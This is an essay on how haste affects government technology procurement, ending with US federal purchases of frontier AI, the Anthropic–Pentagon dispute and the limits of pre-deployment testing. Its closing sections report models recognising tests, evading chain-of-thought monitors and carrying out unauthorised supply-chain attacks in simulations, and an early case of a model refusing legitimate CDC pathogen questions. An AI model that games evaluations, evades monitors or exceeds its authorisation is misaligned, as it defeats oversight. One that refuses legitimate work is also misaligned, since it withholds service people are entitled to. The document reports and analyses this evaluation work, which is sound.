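The true gap in failure rates is 10 percentage points, but someone who read only the audits would put it at 35. If the auditors had examined half of the ordinary failures too, the audited rates would be 77 and 68 percent. Both would be much too high, but the gap between them would be about right. The audits exaggerate the gap because auditors pay extra attention to projects that were both hurried and unsuccessful.

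Haste might not have caused even the true gap of 10 points. Emergency projects also tend to be large and unfamiliar, and either could make them fail. To isolate haste, researchers need to compare otherwise similar purchases that officials made under different amounts of pressure.

### Slow projects fail too

The National Audit Office's *Government's approach to technology suppliers* (2025) draws on a decade of audits of British technology projects. It gives the costs and delays of five large programmes, none of which began as an emergency purchase.

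| Programme | Cost increase | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile network for the emergency services | £1,788 million (19%) | 7 years |
| Universal Credit, a welfare benefit | £912 million (45%) | 6 years |
| Police database | £457 million (68%) | 5 years |
| Border systems | £112 million (56%) | 3 years |
| Electronic tags for offenders | £23 million (18%) | 8 years |

The total increase is about £3.3 billion, though some of it is inflation, particularly for Universal Credit. The tags show how little extra time can help. In 2012 the Ministry of Justice signed contracts for a "world-leading" ankle tag that would combine radio and satellite tracking, without knowing whether any company could make one. After two failed procurements, it bought ordinary tags instead, and in 2022 it closed the programme with the service no different from what it had been in 2014.

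These five programmes have the same weakness as evidence, since auditors chose them. The government's ratings of its major projects are a better guide because they cover the whole portfolio, apart from projects it keeps confidential, and not just programmes selected because they had gone wrong. In 2022-23 it rated 5 of 31 digital programmes red, meaning success appeared unachievable, and only four green. Across all 232 programmes, it rated 23 red. The number of red digital programmes is small, and a rating is not a final result.

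The National Audit Office traces much of the trouble to a lasting shortage of skills. The British public sector spends at least £14 billion a year on digital technology, and 15 people in the government's central commercial team manage relations with its 19 largest digital suppliers. Technology chiefs in several departments told the auditors that colleagues could exclude them from advising on purchases, and some heard about a purchase only after the contract was signed. Commercial teams also removed requirements that specialists considered essential and counted the cuts as savings. The government's review, published the same month as the auditors' report, found that the public sector had no "cohesive digital sourcing strategy", according to Computer Weekly's *NAO flags shortcomings in government preferential pricing deals with big tech suppliers* (2025).

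Digital leaders told the auditors that pressure to deliver often makes programme teams rush to award a contract before anyone has properly understood what it is for. But departments create some of this pressure themselves by losing track of when their existing contracts expire. Poor management can therefore cause both the hurry and the failure, in which case a simple comparison of hurried and unhurried projects would overstate the effect of haste.

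### The last week of September

American budget law creates something close to an experiment on haste, because agencies rush to spend every year, with or without a crisis. Most federal agencies must commit their yearly money by 30 September or return it to the Treasury, so they spend heavily in the final days. The deadline is fixed, though it comes from the budget calendar and not from a political promise.

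Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spend 4.9 times as much on procurement in the last week of the year as in an average week. They then compared the quality of large technology projects begun in that week with that of projects begun at other times. Their data, described in their 2013 working paper, cover 686 projects worth $130 billion at 27 agencies. The projects came from a public website that tracked major federal technology spending, so auditors had no part in choosing them.

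Each project had a score based on its costs, timeliness and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. In the published version, projects started in the last week had at least 2.3 times the odds of a lower score, according to the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017). If one ordinary project in five scored badly, which is odds of 1 to 4, then more than one last-week project in three would score badly.

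The year-end difference in quality looks bigger when measured by spending than by number of projects, because a few very large projects scored poorly. In the working paper, projects in the bottom two of five score bands made up 49 percent of spending in the last week of the year and 9 percent in the rest of the year. By number of projects, the shares were 11 and 6 percent. The sample also left out projects that agencies had already cancelled or finished. Liebman and Mahoney think this made the year-end effect look smaller than it was, since the worst rushed projects had probably been cancelled.

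They also tested other explanations. The drop in quality was about as large when they compared projects from the same office, which suggests it wasn't caused by weak purchasing offices that both delay and buy badly. Information officers who had arrived more recently gave similar scores, so memories of the September rush probably don't explain the low ratings. The cost and schedule ratings alone showed no clear difference, so the result depends on the officers' judgement. This weakens the finding less than it might seem to, because agencies could reset a missed milestone and then appear to be on time.

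Liebman and Mahoney could not rule out one rival explanation, that agencies save their least important projects for September and buy them only if money is left over. Such projects would be poor however carefully officials bought them. Some evidence points to time pressure. Competitions in the last week of the fiscal year were 1.7 percentage points more likely to attract only one bid, on a base of 20 percent, and officials were slightly more likely to use contracts that pay by the hour, which they can sign without specifying the work exactly. But Liebman and Mahoney could not say how much of the drop in quality came from haste and how much from the low priority of the projects.

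The Justice Department is an exception to the September deadline. Since 1992 it has been able to move some unspent money into a fund for technology and similar purchases in later years. It made only 3.4 percent of its technology spending in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1 percent at other agencies, so removing the deadline seems to remove the rush. The American Economic Association adds that the department "uniquely maintains project quality" at the end of the year, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the department's 15 projects in the working paper began in the last week, though it had the department's highest score.

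Giuffrida and Raiteri (2022) came closer to measuring how an official's time affects results. They studied research and development contracts, using unexpected retirements among purchasing officers to identify changes in workload that were unrelated to the contracts. With the budget and the number of purchases held constant, one more officer raised the probability that a contract produced patents by 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that overworked officers had too little time for the key specifications and gave suppliers poorer guidance. Patents are a narrow measure of success, but low priorities can't easily explain this result, since the same offices were buying the same amount.

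### When buyers get more freedom

Emergency procurement also gives officials more discretion over whom they invite to bid. Researchers have studied this mainly in Italian public works, such as roads and buildings.

In the early 2000s, Italian authorities had to hold an open auction for most works worth more than €300,000. According to a 2013 draft paper by Coviello and colleagues, they could negotiate with a small group of invited firms fairly easily below that threshold, but only in a disaster or other emergency above it. A €295,000 road repair and a €305,000 one are almost the same job, so any sudden difference in results at the threshold probably comes from the rule. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It stops working if officials shrink or split projects to get under the threshold, because the projects on either side are then no longer alike.

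*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) applied this method to a large database of works contracts. Just below the threshold, where buyers had more discretion, the winner was about 5 percentage points more likely to be a firm that had won another contract from the same buyer within a year. That is a large increase from an average of about 10 percent. But the extra discretion did not worsen the measured results, and it may have improved them. A buyer who keeps returning to one firm may be favouring it, or may have learned that the firm finishes on time.

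Italy later raised the limit in stages, to €1 million by 2011, to award contracts faster and stimulate the economy. Negotiated awards grew from 10 percent of the total in 2006 to 60 percent in 2012. *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether corruption followed. It matched the owners and managers of firms in more than 200,000 auctions between 2000 and 2016 against a confidential list of people whom Italy's domestic intelligence agency suspected of crimes. About 17 percent of the works went to firms with at least one person under investigation for corruption.

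Negotiated awards were no more likely than open auctions to go to investigated firms, except when officials invited fewer bidders than the law required. In those cases the probability rose by 1.9 percentage points, or 11 percent. Most officials followed the rule, and Decarolis and colleagues calculate that the wider use of negotiation increased awards to investigated firms by only 0.05 percent, while discretion reduced delays by 14 percent. An investigation does not prove guilt, and the comparison is weaker evidence than one at a threshold, although it is between auctions run by the same authority.

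*Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2017) found worse results in Italian towns between 2009 and 2013. After a reform gave officials more discretion, politically connected firms won a larger share of contracts, and the winning firms were less productive. These effects were concentrated in towns with less competent politicians and officials and in towns with more corruption.

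*Corruption in the Times of Pandemia* (Gallego, Prem and Vargas, 2020) found a similar division in Colombia's pandemic contracts. The study used an algorithm to estimate which municipalities had been most prone to corruption before Covid-19. Once the emergency began, the riskier municipalities increased their use of contracts without competition more than the others did, and the average value of those contracts rose too. The increase was greatest for goods and services related to the crisis. All of the municipalities faced the same pandemic, so the shock alone can't explain the difference. But the study measured how officials awarded contracts, and it did not show that anyone stole money or that the goods were bad.

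### Why the results differ

The Italian reforms let officials save time on the competition, while the September deadline also leaves them less time to work out what they need. Losing that planning time matters less for a road, because engineers have long experience specifying roads and an inspector can measure the finished surface. Deciding what software should do is often the hardest part of buying it, and a mistake may not show until people use it. Results from Italian roads are therefore weak evidence that a government can safely hurry a complex technology purchase.

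Buyers' skill explains much of the rest. Decarolis and colleagues cite cross-country research in which limits on officials' discretion were associated with better results only where public administration was weak. They also cite several other studies in which such limits helped most where buyers were less able. A capable official can use discretion to avoid a bad supplier that is the cheapest, while a less capable one is more likely to make mistakes that the rules would have prevented. If so, haste does the most harm in departments that were already buying badly, and the British auditors found that many were.

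The researchers also measured different things. A firm with friends in local government can still finish a road on time, so Coviello and colleagues and Baltrunaite and colleagues could both be right. None of these studies covers software bought in a hurry during a sudden shock, the case that matters most for frontier AI. The nearest evidence comes from comparing projects that governments built under the same pressure.

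### Two German apps

In late April 2020 the German federal government hired SAP and Deutsche Telekom, without competitive bidding, to build an app that would warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The Corona-Warn-App came out on 16 June, about seven weeks later. The government had first favoured a design that stored contact data centrally, but dropped it after protests from privacy researchers. The final version kept records of encounters on people's phones, using software built by Apple and Google.

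The developers published the code before the launch so outside programmers could look for and report faults. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency also tested the app. These checks missed a fault that came to light in July 2020. On some phones, the app had not been checking for risky encounters in the background, so some users could have received warnings late. The cost also rose to several times the first estimates as the government added functions. But the app never had a major data leak, and tens of millions of people downloaded it.

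Luca, a private app with a well-known rapper among its backers, instead stored the contact details of people who scanned a code at a restaurant or concert, so that health offices could trace them after an infection. In early 2021, 13 of Germany's 16 states bought licences, for more than €20 million in total. The company released the app's source code only after public pressure.

Security researchers soon found serious faults in Luca. In April 2021 they showed that anyone with a picture of the code on a Luca key fob, which the company offered to people without smartphones, could look up where the fob's owner had recently checked in. In May another researcher showed that an attacker could hide commands in contact details, and that these commands might run on a health office's computer when staff opened the data in a spreadsheet. The company said it had fixed both problems. That November, a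 higher regional court in Rostock ruled that the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern had bought its Luca licence unlawfully, because it had awarded the contract directly without properly considering rival products.

Both purchases were direct awards in the same pandemic, but the states that chose Luca had more time than the federal government had for the Corona-Warn-App. By then Germany had been dealing with Covid-19 for a year, and several companies sold check-in apps. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Luca had to collect names and telephone numbers to satisfy the states' tracing rules, so it had more data to leak than the Corona-Warn-App, which could avoid holding them. But what to build was partly a choice, and the federal app added its own check-in function in April 2021 without asking for anyone's name.

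### Furlough and the Green Homes Grant

On 20 March 2020 the British government promised to pay most of the wages of employees whose work had stopped. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, opened the claims system on 20 April. This furlough scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion.

HMRC could build the furlough scheme in a month because it already had most of the data and staff it needed. Employers had been sending it payroll data every payday for years, so it knew who worked where and what they earned. Staff who already ran the tax systems did much of the work. The rule was also simple. The state would pay 80 percent of an employee's usual wages, up to £2,500 a month. HMRC limited claims to people who had appeared in payroll data before a cut-off date, which made it hard to claim for invented employees.

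HMRC could not tell from payroll data whether someone on furlough was still working, and this became a main source of fraud. It first estimated that error and fraud took 8.7 percent of furlough payments in the scheme's first financial year, about £5.3 billion. It later lowered its estimate to around 5 percent over the whole scheme, or £3.5 billion. Some of this loss resulted from paying claims quickly. Checking every claim first would have reduced it, but many employers could not have waited for the money.

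The Green Homes Grant, another British scheme from 2020, had three times as long to prepare as furlough and did worse. It gave households vouchers towards insulation and other energy improvements. Furlough responded to a sudden shock, but here the Treasury set a fixed deadline, which left the business department 12 weeks to design the scheme, hire a supplier and open. No bidder thought it could finish the required digital application system in time, according to the National Audit Office, but the department went ahead.

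The department was still working out the scheme while it was buying the system. It left some contract terms until after the award, and the supplier complained that the requirements were complex, unclear and changing. To save time, the department also used a standard government contract that paid costs plus a margin and gave the supplier no financial reason to process vouchers promptly. Staff had to handle applications partly by hand, and the full system was not in place when the scheme closed.

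### Ukraine's move to foreign clouds

Ukrainian law barred public bodies from keeping state data in commercial clouds until parliament changed it on 17 February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Officials could then copy population, land and tax records to data centres abroad, where Russian missiles could not reach them. Amazon sent in suitcase-sized storage devices for some of the data.

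That June, Microsoft reported that Ukrainian officials had moved many of the government's most important systems within ten weeks, and that a Russian missile attack early in the war had targeted a government data centre. Both companies had an interest in telling this story, and nobody can say how much data Ukraine would have lost otherwise. But the government kept providing digital services during the invasion, and keeping copies on foreign servers was a sensible protection against bombing.

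Most of the help was free at first, so Ukraine may face the same kind of lock-in as the American agencies that accepted Microsoft's free upgrades. Lock-in would still be much better than having no records.

### What the quick successes had in common

The clearest difference is how much already existed when the hurry began. HMRC had payroll data and people who understood it, and Ukraine's officials had working databases to copy. The Corona-Warn-App's developers could rely on Apple and Google for the hardest part, measuring encounters between phones. The Green Homes Grant needed a new supplier, a new system and a new policy all at once.

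A simple specification also helped. HMRC's wage formula left little room for dispute, and staff can test a copied database by comparing it with the original. A department that is still deciding its policy can't give a supplier a specification that clear, however many weeks it has. The American evidence on overworked purchasing officers fits this, because they lacked time to write specifications.

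Openness mattered most for the two apps. Outsiders found faults in both. They could examine the federal app's code before millions of people installed it, but much of the criticism of Luca came after the states had paid. Openness is less useful where secrecy protects the system, and Ukraine would have been foolish to publish the location of its backups. HMRC also needed openness less, because employers noticed quickly if a payment was missing.

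Legal preparation made the most difference in Ukraine. Without it, officials would have had to choose between breaking the law and leaving the data within range of missiles. Mecklenburg-Vorpommern could lawfully buy an app quickly by comparing the products on sale, but it did not use this procedure properly.

These four conditions are a plausible but untested explanation. The successes and the audited failures are all famous cases, and there may be forgotten projects that had good data and a simple specification but still failed. The conditions also overlap, because an experienced team is more likely to write a simple specification. But seven weeks were enough to build one German app and four were enough for furlough, while the Ministry of Justice spent ten years on its tags.

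## Do the same failures appear in government buying of frontier AI?

If the older cases are a guide, a government that adopts frontier AI quickly is likely to become dependent on suppliers that charged little at first, keep poor records of its decisions, and use products before anyone has tested them properly. The United States is a good place to check, because its agencies bought frontier AI early and a lawsuit has made many of their internal emails and memos public.

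Governments bought most of their frontier AI in a competitive rush, without relying on emergency exceptions. If the failures seen in crisis procurement also appear here, emergency law can't be the cause, but even if they don't, a real emergency might still produce them.

### The one-dollar deals

In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) offered agencies chat assistants for almost nothing through its OneGov programme. An entire agency could have OpenAI's ChatGPT for $1, Google's Gemini for $0.47 or xAI's Grok for $0.42. Sources differ on the price of Anthropic's Claude. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) describes an offer to agencies at $1 a year, but Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, gives the price as $1 per user. A department of 80,000 people would pay $1 by the first account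 and $80,000 by the second. By comparison, OpenAI's licence fee of $15 per user a month would cost the same department $14.4 million a year.

The cheap deals began to expire in autumn 2026. GSA had already agreed to extend some of them by mid-August, according to *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026). OpenAI then switched to charging by the token, at half its usual rates and with no licence fee (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026). Anthropic made a similar change in late October, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (FedScoop, 2026). Google kept its old price and extended its deal twice (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

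| Assistant | Price in 2025 | End of the cheap deal | New terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50% off token prices until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per user or per agency | 31 October 2026, after one extension | 40% off token prices |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Not yet announced |

So far this resembles Microsoft's White House Offer, where agencies started paying after the free year ended. GSA has also begun charging agencies for USAi, its platform for using several companies' models. But OpenAI and Anthropic moved agencies to a discounted price rather than full price, and neither requires a minimum purchase.

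OneGov also made rival assistants available to every agency. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its staff ChatGPT a couple of months before Claude, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. An agency that already uses two assistants can move work between them fairly cheaply, which limits how much more one supplier can charge than the other.

The new bills will be harder to predict. The AI agent in the earlier example, which reread a case file forty times, cost $21 per task at list price, or $12.60 with Anthropic's discount. If 10,000 employees each ran one such task every working day, their department would pay about $31.5 million a year at the discounted price. If they each had the file summarised once a day instead, it would pay less than $800,000. Under the old deal, it would have paid $10,000 at most.

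Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, warned that "a small group of power users" could account for much of the cost, FedScoop reported. A percentage discount also gives little protection if the supplier can raise its list prices.

GSA credits OneGov with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. Agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have bought as many licences at the higher price, and many would probably have bought fewer.

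### When agencies had to drop Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies like the Defense Department. The cause was a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The order abruptly tested how dependent civilian agencies had become on Anthropic's products.

Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) predicted that agencies would scramble to unwind major projects, but several cut off access to Claude within days. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, records that the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once and that the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. It also records that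 Homeland Security leaders told staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall.

Some of these agencies had little to cancel. The personnel office was still running a pilot. Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive* (2026) noted that one State Department bureau had placed an order with Anthropic that February for just $18,960.

HHS had made Claude available to its whole workforce. On 2 March it cut off access and told staff to move their work to its other approved AI tools. It also told them that day to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it was still finding out what relied on Claude when it cut off access. An employee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS, told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*).

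The FDA also had its own assistant, Elsa, which ran on Claude. After the ban, the agency began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini. This is good evidence against strong lock-in, because staff could keep using a familiar tool while the agency replaced the underlying model. But the FDA switched because the president had banned Anthropic, and FedScoop did not report what the switch cost or how well Elsa worked afterwards.

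A federal judge in California blocked the ban on civilian use on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic's products to its platforms and contracts on 3 April, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and again in July. The Energy Department's top technology official said "everybody wants" Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

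An agency's return to Claude after moving its work elsewhere would suggest that it preferred the product, because it had already done much of the work of switching. But the interruption lasted only five weeks, and some agencies may have waited for the courts instead of moving.

### The health department's sole-source notice

HHS provides the clearest sign of lock-in. On 19 October 2026, twelve days before Claude's one-dollar deal was due to end, the department announced plans to give Anthropic a sole-source award. It called this "a limited continuity of services award" to keep Claude running until it could hold a competition.

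In the notice, HHS listed what it needed, including chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis and administrative controls. It argued that only Claude could meet the need, because Claude is Anthropic's proprietary product and the requirement was to continue its existing Claude service. This reasoning is circular, because no rival can meet a need defined as the product a department already uses. A department could justify renewing nearly any software contract the same way.

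Jessica Tillipman, the procurement specialist who had criticised Microsoft's free upgrades, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She read it as the department saying, "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going". If switching was too painful or expensive, she said, the department had negotiated badly despite many warnings. She also thought the listed services were fairly general for a chatbot, so she doubted that only one company could supply them.

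The department's own conduct supports her. In March it told staff to use its other AI tools for their work, so it evidently thought those tools could replace Claude, at least well enough to comply with the president's order. Seven months later it said that no other tool was adequate.

A short extension can still be defended. Staff had already lost Claude once that year, and ending the service again in the middle of a purchase would have disrupted their work for little benefit. The ban had also left Claude's future in government uncertain for part of the time when HHS might have planned a competition. But the department knew the cheap deal was temporary, so it could foresee the deadline, as the NHS could with the end of its first term with Palantir.

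HHS says it will eventually buy AI services through a multiple-award blanket purchase agreement, in which a department sets terms with several suppliers in advance and its offices then order from whichever one suits them. When the notice appeared, FedScoop could not establish whether the competition for this agreement had begun, and neither HHS nor Anthropic answered its questions. It was also unclear which existing agreements the award would continue.

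GSA announced its 40 percent discount on Claude eight days after the notice. If the department can use that price, it may not overpay by much. Even then, rivals would have lost the chance to compete for the interim work, and Anthropic would enter the later competition as the established supplier. FedScoop later reported continuing questions about the award.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, relied on Claude for more sensitive work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. In July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military later used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

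The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

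On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. As the judge in California later pointed out, these threats contradict each other because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential.

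Anthropic refused. On 27 February Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, including work unrelated to defence.

Even then, the department could not give up Claude immediately. Hegseth told Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months, and officials gave the department's offices 180 days to remove it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract terms and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

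Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and it did have alternatives. It had signed similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, and OpenAI announced a new deal within hours of the break. Having several suppliers made it possible to drop one, although the change still required a six-month transition.

Anthropic also depended on the government. It told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Unlike an ordinary buyer, the government can threaten a supplier's business with other customers as well as its own contracts with that supplier. Microsoft and Palantir benefited when agencies found it hard to leave, but Anthropic was in a weaker position, and Amodei repeatedly offered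 to help the department move to another supplier.

Michael had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company showed that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not dispute this in California. But the department will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train those, so a buyer that fully controls its installed copy can still depend on the developer for the next one.

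### How the two rulings fit together

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | Section 3252, on the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
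| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |
| View of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| View of the urgency | Government had not shown any | Speed justified hearing Anthropic afterwards |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its views. She also found that the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage and similar acts by an adversary. She struck down that designation and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

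The D.C. Circuit considered the broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that this law does not require a bad motive, so what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length.

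Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a company that openly enforces the terms of its contract. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

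In practice, as of late 2026, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its systems, including when contractors would use it there, while civilian agencies may buy it. Neither dispute is necessarily over. The government appealed Lin's earlier order blocking the ban, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

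### Records and oversight

The lawsuit also showed how the Defense Department documented its decisions. Lin found that the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their bans. Before designating a supplier under Section 3252, the secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Hegseth made that determination in his letter, but Lin found nothing in the files about which alternatives he had considered. The department conceded that it had made procedural errors.

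This resembles the British pandemic contracts whose paperwork officials completed after the work had begun. It is weaker evidence about buying, because the department was removing a supplier. The D.C. Circuit also accepted the department's reasons under the 2018 law, finding "ample support" for the exclusion.

Katsas wrote that Hegseth had chosen a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each main contractor. This suggests the department had no complete list of where contractors were using it. HHS had the same problem in March, when it had to ask its own staff what depended on Claude. Both departments had adopted Claude faster than they had recorded where it was being used.

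The agreements the department signed with the four developers in 2025 are hard for outsiders to assess. Each has a $200 million ceiling, which is a poor guide to actual spending. The department committed just under $2 million when it announced OpenAI's agreement. It is also buying the prototypes through other transaction agreements, and GAO found pandemic spending under this type of contract hard to trace. Production contracts may follow without another competition, so the most important decisions may come later and attract less attention.

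In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that put more weight on speed. It required the department to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release and to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The clause requirement escalated the dispute with Anthropic. A standard clause can save negotiating time, but it also prevents officials from agreeing to limit the use of a model that its developer considers unreliable for some tasks. GSA has proposed its own clause for civilian contracts.

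The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The public may learn less as a result, since much of what is known about the department's demands came out because Anthropic argued with it openly and then sued. If a supplier quietly accepts similar demands, there is no court record.

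In its 2026 work on AI purchases, GAO urged agencies to collect lessons from those purchases and apply them to later ones. The request is modest, but an agency in a rush can easily neglect it because the benefit goes to whoever buys next. It is too early to say whether the 2025 agreements wasted money. The ArriveCAN audit appeared nearly four years after the app's launch, so a lack of similar findings about frontier AI by December 2026 is weak evidence that no money was wasted.

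### Security and basic function

The security record is better than one would expect from the older cases. Before the Defense Department signed its agreement with Anthropic, the company had been vetted for 18 months for a Top Secret facility clearance, and Claude had received authorisations for the most sensitive unclassified work, including one from FedRAMP. Cloud companies and the department tested each new Claude model before approving it for use, and Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests. HealthCare.gov and the airport portals were tested much less before launch.

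FedRAMP has lost much of its staff, and the 30-day target leaves less time to examine each new model. Both are reasons to expect more mistakes in its authorisations, but neither is evidence that any have happened.

An early failure occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests. Safeguards meant for the general public can easily block disease specialists' legitimate questions about dangerous pathogens. Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement to suit the agency's work, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Officials would probably have noticed the problem before staff did if they had first tested the product on a sample of their own questions.

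A larger security risk comes from frontier AI's ability to find weaknesses in other software. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. It offered free help to national security customers. Officials had good reason to accept, since attackers may soon find the same weaknesses with their own AI. But like the White House Offer, this was free help from a supplier in response to a security threat, so agencies may come to depend on Mythos in the same way.

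Finding flaws faster also means having to repair them faster. A patch can break working software if staff install it without enough testing, but each day of testing leaves the flaw open to anyone else who has found it. For the most sensitive systems, it may be better to patch quickly and risk a short outage than to test longer and risk a break-in.

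## How far does frontier AI differ from earlier technology?

A body scanner or a benefits website does the same thing every day until someone alters it, and its buyer can usually write down what it should do. A frontier AI model handles requests that nobody listed in advance, and its supplier may replace it within months. However, governments can choose among several nearly equivalent frontier models, which they could not do with HealthCare.gov. Some of these differences make the older failures more likely to recur, and others less likely.

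### Testing without a complete specification

The spreadsheet that delayed the reporting of Covid-19 cases in England failed at a known row limit, so a single test with too many rows would have exposed the fault. A frontier model has no published limit of this kind. Its response to a request can change with the wording or after a long series of other steps, and an agency can test only a few of the situations its staff will create.

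Two tests of the same model can support opposite conclusions about whether it behaves better than an older one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the model's launch in September 2026, reported a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Astra never did, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did 48 percent of the time. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, ran different exercises. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published later that month, reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol. Both results can be right, but an official who had read only the first would have wrongly expected Astra to do better than Sol in the second.

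Six days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the model's system card, the technical report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and safety tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

This strengthens the prediction that governments will use frontier AI before they have tested it properly, since even a patient buyer can't test it completely. Short tests are still worth running, because a few weeks can be enough to find a particular fault if the testers know what to look for. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers 18 days of outside work on OpenAI's next flagship model. The testers found that an early variant, with one layer of protection switched off, rarely refused a set of dangerous biology requests, while variants with full safeguards refused throughout.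 OpenAI supplied a corrected variant that refused all the requests, and released the model four days after receiving the final report.

### Models that recognise a test

Test results are harder to trust when a product can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions while the tests ran. Engineers installed that software deliberately, but training can give a frontier model the ability to detect tests without anyone intending it.

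Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. A year later, according to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

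A model's awareness that it is being tested does no damage by itself, a point OpenAI makes about "metagaming", its broader term for a model's reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it. A model that recognises a test may behave exactly as it would elsewhere, but evaluators can no longer tell from a good score whether it does.

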